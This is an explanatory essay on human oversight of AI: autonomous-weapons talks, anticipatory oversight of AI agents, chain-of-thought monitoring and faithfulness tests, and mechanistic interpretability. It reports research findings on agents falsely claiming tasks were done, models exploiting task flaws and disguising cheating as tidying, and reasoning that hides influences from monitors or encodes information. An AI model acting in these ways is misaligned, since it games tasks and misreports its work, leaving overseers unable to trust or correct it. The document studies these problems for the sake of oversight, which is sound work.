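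Whether people can meet the standard depends on the system and the job. If trained officers keep missing the planted errors, the lender could give them a narrower task. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a model proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has one answer, the decision goes through automatically. If it has several, a person chooses among them. The officers would then see fewer files and could spend longer on each, but they would no longer see cases where the model is confident but wrong, so someone else would have to check a sample of the automatic decisions.

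## Meaningful human control of weapons and AI agents

Nobody can reverse a missile strike the way a loan officer can reverse a wrongly refused application. An autonomous weapon may also be out of radio contact when it picks a target, so the people who use it have to exercise most of their control beforehand. Campaigners call for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots called an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects in the setting where people use it "a key component" of such control.

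### The weapons talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted the elements of a possible agreement.

According to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the experts' draft of November 2024 would have banned weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Their draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had no such ban. It said only that such judgement and control "is needed" to comply with international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. But it prohibited using a weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires.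 It also asked states to test weapons and train their commanders and operators, to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood".

These demands concern what the weapon will do, so an officer could meet them without knowing how it recognizes a target. A July 2026 draft asked for more, including "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability", and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep those requirements. It also proposed limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would leave commanders with less to anticipate, because a tank is a military target wherever it goes, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians when the weapon strikes.

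IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post story, reports that the United States and Russia forced a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI out of the final text. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Xinhua report on the same story, adds that they got requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation deleted. Tan does not list the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate among the deletions. But even a well-trained commander cannot anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves erratically.

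The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarized it a few days later at a meeting, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In his summary, the report requires that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood". If the report uses that wording, its requirement is weaker than "are understood", because a weapon could meet it if its effects were understandable in principle, even if the officer who launched it did not understand them.

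The wording on control changed too. The December draft had "human judgement and control", in which "human" naturally covers both nouns. A United Nations transcript of the last day records Turkey's view that the phrase "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard. The new order makes it less clear that the control has to be human.

Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) identifies a difficulty with the report's definition of an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". In a network of sensors and launchers, the parts that find, check and attack a target may change from one strike to the next. An officer who has to understand the weapon may therefore not know in advance which parts it will include.

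Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regretted that the group's report did not fully reflect its progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The convention's review conference in November was supposed to decide whether to start negotiations. Halfway through the talks, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text shrank during the last night. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 a.m. it had been replaced with "elaborate". States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its legal status open. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to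 American and Russian opposition. No treaty therefore requires anyone to understand an autonomous weapon beyond what humanitarian law already requires of people who plan attacks.

### American policy and a British proposal

The US Defense Department avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", with controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators". The department's 2020 ethical principles for AI add that relevant staff should have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology and of how it works in operation. "Appropriate" leaves open how much judgment or understanding is needed, much as "properly" does in Article 14 of the AI Act. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within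 90 days, but according to Tan, the government had not published a new version by late September.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants states to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, a commitment that would extend well beyond weapons. He made the call in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, and warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

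The weapons talks suggest that states will agree more easily on the word "control" than on what it requires. Russia said at the September meeting that human control helps ensure compliance with humanitarian law, then added that each state should decide for itself what form that control takes.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They proposed that a system must meet two conditions, tracking and tracing.

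A system tracks a reason if its behaviour would be different if the reason were different. Suppose a weapon has found an enemy tank, and consider one reason against attacking it, that the crew has surrendered. To find out whether the weapon tracks this reason:

1. Take a case in which the crew is still fighting, and see whether the weapon attacks.
2. Change only the reason, so that the crew has surrendered.
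3. See whether the weapon now holds its fire.

A weapon that attacks whether or not the crew surrenders does not track surrender. A weapon that runs out of ammunition just as the crew surrenders does not track it either, because it would have stopped shooting anyway.

What meaningful human control requires depends largely on which reasons a system has to track. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons bear on the next action, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car. Distal reasons are broader plans and values, such as the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. A car can brake for every pedestrian and still ignore the driver's wish. Similarly, a weapon might avoid every civilian it encounters but keep fighting after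 a ceasefire.

Herman Veluwenkamp adds that the reasons must be ones that really count for or against an action, not just whatever moves the person in charge. If a commander wants revenge on a village, a weapon that carries out this wish is not under meaningful control in this sense.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand the moral side, which in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording means seeing that others may legitimately hold her responsible for what the system does.

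Only the tracing condition requires human understanding. A weapon that responded to every surrender, ceasefire and passing civilian would meet the tracking condition, but it would fail tracing if nobody knew how it did so, or even that it did. Soldiers know exactly what an ordinary landmine does and how terrible the results can be, so it meets the tracing condition. It fails tracking because it explodes under a child just as it does under a soldier. Someone still has to find out whether a system tracks the right reasons, which takes answers to what-if questions like the ones about Ana's loan. Those answers are evidence that the system meets the tracking condition, but they are not part of the condition.

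The tracing condition is also easy to meet formally without achieving its purpose. The one person who understands the weapon could be a designer who left the company years ago and knows nothing about the town where an army is now using it. A law based on this condition should require the person who decides on the attack to understand the weapon.

### An operator who knows only the error rates

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine an opaque program that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human deciding what to do next can watch the video and see that the person has no weapon, but if the program is built into an autonomous weapon, nobody may be able to stop the attack. They also point out that users may not know what mistakes an opaque system could make, so they can't set limits to prevent them.

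How much an operator can do without this knowledge depends on where she uses the weapon. Suppose Iris operates a drone that searches an area by itself and attacks tanks. In tests, it attacked 95 percent of the tanks it came across and 1 percent of the civilian cars and lorries. Iris knows these figures but not how the drone's neural network tells a tank from a lorry. The table assumes the drone comes across every vehicle in the area once.

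| Area | Tanks | Civilian vehicles | Civilian vehicles Iris expects it to attack | Civilian vehicles it attacks on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open front line | 20 | 20 cars and lorries | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Town | 2 | 400 cars and lorries | 4 | 4 |
| Farmland at harvest | 20 | 10 cars and lorries, 10 combine harvesters | 0.2 | 4.1 |

The same drone hits a civilian vehicle in about one attack in a hundred on the front line, but in about two in three in the town. Iris can work this out from the error rates and a rough count of the vehicles, and it gives her an excellent reason not to send the drone into the town. She understands its effects in these two areas well enough to make a responsible decision.

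The farmland is different because the network has learned to identify targets by a long tube on top of the vehicle. Combine harvesters have a long pipe for unloading grain, and the drone attacks 40 percent of them. Iris's estimate, which she based on the drone's good track record, is about twenty times too low here because the tests included no harvesters.

If Iris knew about the tube, she might think of harvesters. But she can avoid this mistake without knowing how the network works. Engineers could test the drone on farm vehicles, or she could use it only in places like those where it was tested. To meet the tracing condition, she therefore needs to know the error rates, what is in the area, and which conditions the tests left out. An examiner could check this by describing ten areas to her and asking in which of them the published figures apply.

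The experts' December draft also suggested limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. If Iris allows the drone only two attacks, it can hit at most two harvesters, even if she never considered that it might hit harvesters. But the draft banned weapons unless people can both anticipate and limit their effects, so limiting the number of attacks would not be enough if Iris did not know what the drone might hit.

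### Deferring to a machine's moral verdict

The moral half of tracing raises a different problem. Suppose Iris's commander wants to destroy a radar station in an attack that will probably kill three civilians. Humanitarian law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The commander asks an AI system whether the attack is proportionate. It answers yes, and she orders the strike without considering the question herself.

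If the system is reliable, the commander may know that the attack is proportionate. But on Hills's account, she doesn't understand why it is, because she couldn't explain the verdict in her own words or judge a similar case. If she heard that the radar had broken down the day before, she might not realize that the attack had lost most of its military advantage, and that killing three people was therefore no longer justified.

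Whether the commander meets the tracing condition depends on how strictly we read it. She can see that people will hold her responsible, which is all that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's detailed wording requires. But they also say the condition requires a "proper moral understanding", and if this includes understanding why the attack is right or wrong, she fails. The stricter reading fits the purpose of tracing better. If a relative of one of the dead asks why the attack was justified, "the system told me so" explains only why the commander believed it was. Hills similarly argues that people have reason to seek moral understanding for themselves, not just correct verdicts, partly because they need to justify their actions to others.

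Commanders already take advice from lawyers, and few people object. But a lawyer can explain the advice and answer questions until the commander sees the point. An AI system could do this too. If its explanation enabled the commander to judge the case with the broken radar, she would have moral understanding, even though she got it from an AI system.

A harder objection is that the machine might be better at these judgments. If deferring to it would save civilian lives, it seems perverse to prefer a commander who understands her reasons but gets the answer wrong. One way to keep most of the benefit of deferring is to let the commander call off an attack on the system's advice, even if she doesn't understand the reasons for it, but require her to understand the justification for any attack she orders. Holding fire can also endanger people, but this rule would suit planned attacks, where there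 is usually time to ask for reasons.

Wood and Rebera put more trust in human judgment, arguing that soldiers of good character, with well-trained intuitions and "minimal sufficient knowledge" of an opaque system, can use it responsibly. They also think machines cannot have this judgment because nobody can write it down as rules, and if anyone could, programmers would probably have built it in. This argument is weak, since neural networks learn to do many things that nobody could write rules for. But the case for requiring a commander to understand her reasons for an attack does not depend on it, because she has to answer for the attack even if a machine would have judged better.

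### Setting an agent's rules in advance

AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, create a similar problem in offices. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader whose agent answers her mail and arranges her meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved every action, the agent would save her little time. If she only looked at overall patterns afterwards, she might notice a problem too late. Over a week, for instance, the agent might decline several meetings, each for a sensible reason. The leader would be dismayed to find that most of these were with students, who tend to ask at short notice.

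Baum and colleagues therefore propose *anticipatory oversight*, in which people set the conditions before the agent acts. The leader writes what they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content:

- *Purposes*: what the agent should achieve, and what comes first when aims conflict.
- *Authorization boundaries*: what it may and may not do, such as which files it may send.
- *Considerations*: the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as her duty to her students.
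- *Escalation triggers*: when it must stop and ask her, for example if it is very uncertain.

The agent then works on its own within these conditions. Afterwards the leader checks its actions against the agenda, revises the agenda, and starts again. She doesn't have to foresee everything at the start, because these checks will reveal some commitments she had never thought to write down. She can also test a draft in simulation first.

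This is one way to put tracking into practice, since the agent's behaviour should change when the agenda changes. It also helps determine whose reasons count. The agenda contains the reasons that apply to the leader because of her roles, such as supervisor of students or member of an institution that keeps unpublished work confidential.

The process can fail at four points, and Baum and colleagues identify who has to answer for each.

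| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The leader never wrote that students matter more than journalists | The leader |
| Translation | The system doesn't put the agenda into a form the agent can use | The software turns "protect unpublished work" into a list of banned file names | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent doesn't follow the agenda | It sends out a manuscript that the agenda told it to protect | The provider |
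| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the agent's actions with the agenda | The leader skips the records, or nobody can read them | The leader if she skipped them, the provider if they are unreadable |

Harm can also occur when everyone has done their job. Baum and colleagues hold that the leader must still answer for it by explaining her reasons to the people affected, though she may not deserve blame. David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable for harm they had no chance to foresee. Baum and colleagues reply, following an earlier paper by Maximilian Kiener, that the leader had a chance to take precautions against that kind of harm when she wrote the agenda. Their account ensures that somebody owes an explanation but leaves open who should pay compensation.

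### Whether this control is an illusion

Baum and colleagues admit that an agenda, logs and scheduled reviews can make it look as if someone is in control when nobody is. They answer that three features of their scheme make this illusion easier to recognize, though none prevents it. The agenda has to contain reasons, unlike a compliance checklist. Inspection has to cover long runs of actions, so keeping records is not enough. And the leader remains answerable even if she completed all the paperwork.

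The reply is modest, and it depends on someone checking. A leader who trusts her own paperwork has little reason to check it, and answerability matters mostly after the damage is done. Two simple tests would help. Someone could change one item in the agenda during a trial run and see whether the agent behaves differently. Someone could also plant a few breaches in the records and see whether the leader finds them. If the agent's behaviour stays the same or the leader misses the breaches, her control is at least partly an illusion.

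Under this scheme, the leader has to understand her own commitments well enough to write them down, how the agent is likely to apply them, and how the results compare with what she wanted. She does not have to understand the agent's internal workings. Comparing the results with what she wanted requires records that a person can use. Baum and colleagues would reject a system that produced a million correct justifications in a form that no human could read. They doubt that current agents meet their conditions, and conclude that people should postpone using high-risk agents that cannot be made to meet them.

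Baum and colleagues' account covers one person in charge of one or more agents in a familiar setting. An army has many people in its chain of command, so a weapon's agenda would have several authors, and the account does not work out how those people would share responsibility. An army also can't safely learn by trial and error the way the research leader does, because the first mistake may kill someone. It would have to use simulations and field tests to find most of the gaps.

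The records may also be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and others in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. The research leader should therefore check her calendar and outgoing mail, not just the agent's account of them.

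## Reading the reasoning and internal workings of advanced models

The research leader might learn more from the reasoning her agent writes as it works than from its log of finished tasks. Most advanced models now write such text before they answer or act. Researchers also study the numbers inside a network to find out how it computes an output. Safety proposals recommend both reading a model's reasoning and tracing its computation, but the two methods give people different kinds of understanding.

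### Reasons and mechanisms

Suppose a guest leaves a party at eleven to catch the last train. Once her host knows this reason, he understands why she left. He can see why leaving made sense to her and judge whether she was right to go, without knowing anything about her brain. By contrast, a mechanic understands why an engine stalled by knowing how its parts act on one another. She can't judge whether the engine was right to stall, because it had no reasons.

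Both kinds of understanding help people answer what-if questions. If there had been a later train, the guest would have stayed, and if the fuel filter had been clean, the engine would have kept running. A stated reason can also be false in much the same way as a stated cause. For example, the train was only an excuse if the guest was bored and would have left at eleven anyway.

Researchers study language models both by observing their responses and by examining their internal workings. Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025) compares the first method to behavioural psychology and the second to neuroscience. It is disputable whether a model has reasons in the full sense that a person does, but an overseer can work with the weaker claim that the model's output depends on the considerations in its written reasoning.

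In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a program reads this written reasoning to learn the model's reasons, for instance by looking for a plan to cheat. Baum and colleagues' agenda for an agent also concerns reasons, since it lists the considerations the agent should weigh. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes and how, concerns mechanisms. Its supporters often hope to learn about reasons too, such as whether a model is inclined to deceive people, but that takes a further inference, like working out from a brain scan why the guest left the party.

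### Why models write out their reasoning

A chain of thought is the text a model produces on the way to an answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the working someone jots down for a hard maths problem. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step, so it writes down an intermediate result and uses that as input for the next.

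*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by some 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations, explains why written reasoning helps oversight. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model writes it down, so a long enough calculation has to pass through the text.

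Suppose a model can do 10 steps of a calculation each time information passes through its layers. A 50-step problem takes five passes, so the model has to write down four intermediate results. Now suppose engineers redesign the model to run through the same layers four times before it writes anything. It can then do 40 steps before writing, so it needs to write down only one intermediate result for the same problem, and an overseer has much less to read.

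Korbak and colleagues call this first source of readable reasoning "necessity." The second is "propensity," meaning that models often write out reasoning they could have done silently. Monitoring that relies on this tendency is less secure because the tendency may not last. Even when a hard task forces a model to write out some of its reasoning, the model could write only the harmless part.

There is some reason to expect a reasoning model's written reasoning to be candid, because developers generally reward the model for its final answer and not for the text before it. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to make that text look good. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tasks. Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could lose this advantage by training the reasoning directly, for example to contain nothing offensive. A model might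 then learn to leave bad intentions out of the text without giving them up. Heavier training on final answers alone might also make the text drift away from ordinary English.

### Readable but unfaithful

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways a text can be unfaithful, each needing its own test. The table applies these three ways to a lender that has replaced its formula with a language model.

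| Failure | What happens at the lender | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | The model refuses Ana because of her age, then writes a case about her income | Change a factor that affects the answer, and check whether the text mentions it |
| Scaffolding | The model has to write something in order to work out its answer, but the words don't reflect the calculation | Alter or delete some steps, and see whether the answer changes as it should |
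| Hidden code | The model stores information in its choice of words, such as "late" instead of "missed" | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and see whether the answers get worse |

In the second test, an examiner might change "one missed payment" to "six missed payments" halfway through the reasoning. If the model still reaches the same conclusion, it probably didn't depend on that sentence.

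Someone who reads only the text may notice none of these failures, because a rationalization can be as clear and sensible as a true account. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) therefore separates missing information from poor legibility, where the information is present but hard to make out. It adds a third problem, where the text states the relevant information clearly but the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion.

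### The hint test

The best-known test for rationalization works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer in the hint.
4. Count how often its text acknowledges that the hint influenced it.

The lender could add the note "The branch manager has doubts about this applicant" to some files. If the model approves an applicant without the note and refuses her with it, the refusal depended on the note, and reasoning that mentions only her income would be unfaithful.

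Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran a test of this kind on multiple-choice questions. When a cue influenced its answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. This is a big improvement, but someone who relied on R1's text would still have missed the influence 41 percent of the time.

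The result can also depend heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to R1. R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but reported fewer than 2 percent of the helpful ones. With equal numbers of each, the average would be about 48 percent, and an overseer who knew only that average could not tell which kinds of influence the text was likely to leave out.

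Another difficulty is that models don't always give the same answer twice, so some answers would have changed without any hint. Suppose 200 answers out of 1,000 change when researchers add a hint, but 50 change when they repeat the question without one. Up to a quarter of the switches may then have had nothing to do with the hint, and omitting it from the model's text was accurate in those cases. Researchers can reduce this error by asking each question many times, with and without the hint.

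The test covers only influences that somebody thought to plant. A lender might test notes from branch managers but never think to test applicants' first names. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for unfaithfulness without planting anything, partly by asking a question and then its reverse. A model might answer yes when asked whether Ana is a better risk than Ben, and yes again when asked whether Ben is a better risk than Ana. If it stresses income the first time and payment record the second, it has probably fitted its reasons to its answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than others in this study, but not entirely faithful.

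### What a reader gets from an unfaithful text

Suppose a loan officer reads that the model refused an applicant for low income, when it actually did so because of the manager's note. The officer can follow the reasoning and may find it convincing. On the accounts that require truth, she does not understand why the model refused the applicant. She grasps only a coherent story, a state Riggs calls intelligibility. She would also fail an ability test, because she would wrongly expect the model to approve the applicant if their income were higher.

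She might still learn something true about the applicant. If the income is too low for the loan, the text gives a good reason for refusing, even though it wasn't the model's reason. So an unfaithful text can help someone who only wants to know whether a decision is right, but it is little use for finding out whether the model has a bias or a hidden aim, which is the main thing safety researchers hope to learn from reading a model's reasoning.

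Most models fall somewhere in between, and a reader can test how far to rely on their text by using it to predict their behaviour. Davies and Bearman cite work by Mayne and others, who evaluated 18 leading models and argue that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. Ability tests also measure whether the text helps with prediction. If the officer predicts the model's decisions on altered files better after reading its reasoning than before, the text has taught her something about the model.

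### Measurements from 2026

The most detailed recent results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September. It describes tests in which a second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done. Depending on the test, the monitor could read only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or everything. In one group of tests, the researchers planted a hint or something similar, and the monitor had to determine whether it had influenced Astra's answer.

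OpenAI scored the monitor by its true positive rate and its true negative rate. In essence the score is

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags 80 percent of the influenced answers and passes 90 percent of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores zero, because it passes none of the uninfluenced ones.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions, as one would expect from OpenAI's earlier study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of text. Astra tended to write less, sometimes almost nothing, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When it wrote more, most of the gap closed.

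In a set of health questions labelled "Patient opinion", the planted information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Yet Astra's final answers to the same questions cited the planted information more often than Sol's did, so its answers disclosed more than its reasoning did. In some impossible coding tasks, Astra described cheating as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol wrote more plainly that it was getting round a rule. OpenAI does not take this as proof that Astra was deliberately hiding anything.

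Necessity seems to be weakening along with propensity. According to Davies and Bearman, the set of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning has grown greatly. News outlets reported that OpenAI built Astra to run through its layers repeatedly, like the redesigned model in the 50-step example, though the company has not clearly confirmed this. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, as saying that this design, if the reports are true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

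The trend may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models which predict text better before any further training can also reason better without writing out their steps. Some design changes had the same effect. Training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, can give a model more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI calls these measurements imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

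Other developers report more mixed results. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less in more powerful models.

Training could also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that explicitly training models to be monitorable made their reasoning more useful to monitors, including in models where it had deteriorated, and it links these gains to greater faithfulness. This need not conflict with Korbak and colleagues' warning about training the reasoning directly, because the effect depends on what is rewarded. A model rewarded for text that lets readers predict its behaviour has an incentive to include information that a model rewarded for harmless-looking text would have an incentive to omit.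 Nobody yet knows how well the gains would survive further training.

### Promises, access and the law

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and take them into account when deciding whether to train or release a model. Developers have gone furthest with the second request. Davies and Bearman audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on five indicators:

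- whether qualified outsiders can see the full reasoning and relevant details of the model's design
- how easily people can read the reasoning
- how faithful it is
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitors
- how much reading the reasoning improves on watching actions alone

No company reported all five, but at least one company had reported each.

Commitments about release decisions are vaguer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving readable reasoning "a core goal of the research program". In the system card, OpenAI adds that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI doesn't specify the limit. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports a similar assurance from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the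 position paper. OpenAI still released Astra, and Davies and Bearman infer that concern for reputation may not be enough to keep reasoning readable.

None of the laws discussed so far requires a model to reason in human language. The GDPR gives Ana a right to an explanation of her refusal, and the AI Act will require the lender's system to let overseers interpret its outputs. A lender could in principle meet both requirements with a model that writes down no reasoning. The nearest thing to a rule is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the code turns reporting on monitorability into a filing to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. But a duty to report is much weaker than a duty to keep reasoning readable, since a company could report a poor result and keep selling the model. Davies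 and Bearman describe developers' current disclosures as voluntary.

A law that did require readable reasoning would also have to specify who may read it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in May that OpenAI showed customers summaries of its models' reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic offered a choice of full text or summaries for some models, but by default showed neither for its most powerful ones. A lender that buys such a model may see only a summary, which can misrepresent the original text even when that text accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

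Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend requiring companies to publish their models' full reasoning, because companies would have legal and commercial reasons to train the models to make it look safe. Davies and Bearman would limit outside access to groups such as accredited researchers, governments and evaluators working inside the companies. This seems the better rule, since these readers want to know what the model is really doing and have no reason to mind if the text is embarrassing.

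### From features to a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability doesn't rely on what a model writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The basic difficulty is that a single artificial neuron usually takes part in several unrelated jobs, apparently because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. They dealt with this in stages:

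1. They trained a second network to imitate the first, using 30 million *features* in place of neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a single recognizable concept.
2. They looked at the texts that activate a feature and gave it a label, such as "Texas".
3. For one prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened which others, and dropped the links that hardly affected the output.
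4. They grouped related features together. The result is a diagram of a *circuit*, the chain of steps from prompt to output.
5. They went back to the original model, changed the features in question, and checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

When prompted to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude correctly answered "Austin". It might have memorized the connection, or it might have worked out first that Dallas is in Texas and then that its capital is Austin. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

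The experiments on the original model supported this. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that lead it to name a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

This is very good evidence by Woodward's standard, because the researchers changed one factor inside the model and correctly predicted the result. No one could have learned as much from the model's output, because Claude did the intermediate step without writing "Texas".

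### What a partial circuit can establish

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method's diagrams take as given which earlier words the model draws on, and don't explain how it selects them. People needed a few hours to work out one circuit, even for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work, and at the same success rate about three quarters of them would yield no satisfying insight.

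LIME's explanation of Ana's refusal gave no indication of where it stopped being true. Lindsey and colleagues' circuit diagrams are also idealizations, but they include "error nodes", which record how far the imitation differs from the real model at each point. The researchers therefore know roughly how much they have failed to explain, although they can't say whether the unexplained part matters.

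In the Dallas case, the diagram is a good enough idealization to show that Claude uses a two-step route through Texas, since replacing Texas with California would hardly have worked otherwise. It would be a poor basis for claiming that Claude uses only this route. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude also uses a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin.

Safety questions are often of this second kind. An overseer may need to find only one circuit to show that a model sometimes uses an applicant's age, but to show that it never does, or that it has no tendency to deceive, the overseer must know that nothing relevant is missing from the diagram. Partial circuits cannot provide that assurance while most of the model is unexplained, though they can show that a fault exists or support a claim that testing has already made likely.

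### Amodei's argument

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for understanding mechanisms. He argued that developers grow AI systems more than they build them. They set the conditions for training, but nobody designs the resulting mechanisms, so nobody can reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Watching a system's behaviour isn't enough, he argued, because a deceptive system would behave well while people watched. He compared relying on such observation to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He expected AI systems with great autonomy to become central to the economy and national security, perhaps as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

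Taken literally, this standard is easy to meet. "Humanity" can meet it if a few specialists understand, and the Dallas circuit is enough to show that people are no longer *totally* ignorant. But he aims for much more, something like a brain scan for AI that would have a high chance of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In 2025 he bet that researchers would achieve this within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

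Sceptics can point to how few of a model's concepts researchers have identified. Amodei wrote that researchers had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but that even a small one might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, they had found 3 percent at most. Finding the rest would not solve the problem Humphreys raised, because no person could keep track of a billion concepts and their connections. Any account short enough to grasp must leave out nearly everything, and dangerous behaviour might depend on what it leaves out. Korbak and colleagues are hopeful about the field, but they too think it needs further breakthroughs to become a reliable tool for oversight.

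Defenders can reply that nobody understands an engine molecule by molecule either. Mechanics describe it at a higher level, in terms of pistons and valves, and can safely ignore what lies below. If neural networks have such a level, people may one day understand them well without knowing every feature. But engineers designed engines in separate parts so that they could think about them this way, and training doesn't organize a network for that purpose. Amodei himself mentions economies and snowflakes as things that people understand in principle but not in detail. Knowing how snowflakes form doesn't let anyone predict the shape of the next one, and an overseer of an AI system may need to predict what it will do next.

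A less ambitious approach is to look for warning signs without explaining the whole mechanism. In the system card, OpenAI mentions one possible addition to reading a model's reasoning, activation monitoring, which means tracking the numbers inside the network as it runs. People could come to trust such an alarm because of its track record, as they do a smoke detector, even if nobody could say exactly why the pattern it detects is associated with misbehaviour.

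Amodei did not want a law requiring companies to examine their models in this way. He thought it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do", and preferred that companies disclose how they use interpretability in their safety tests. His essay also describes an exercise that could be the basis for a more definite requirement. One team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools.

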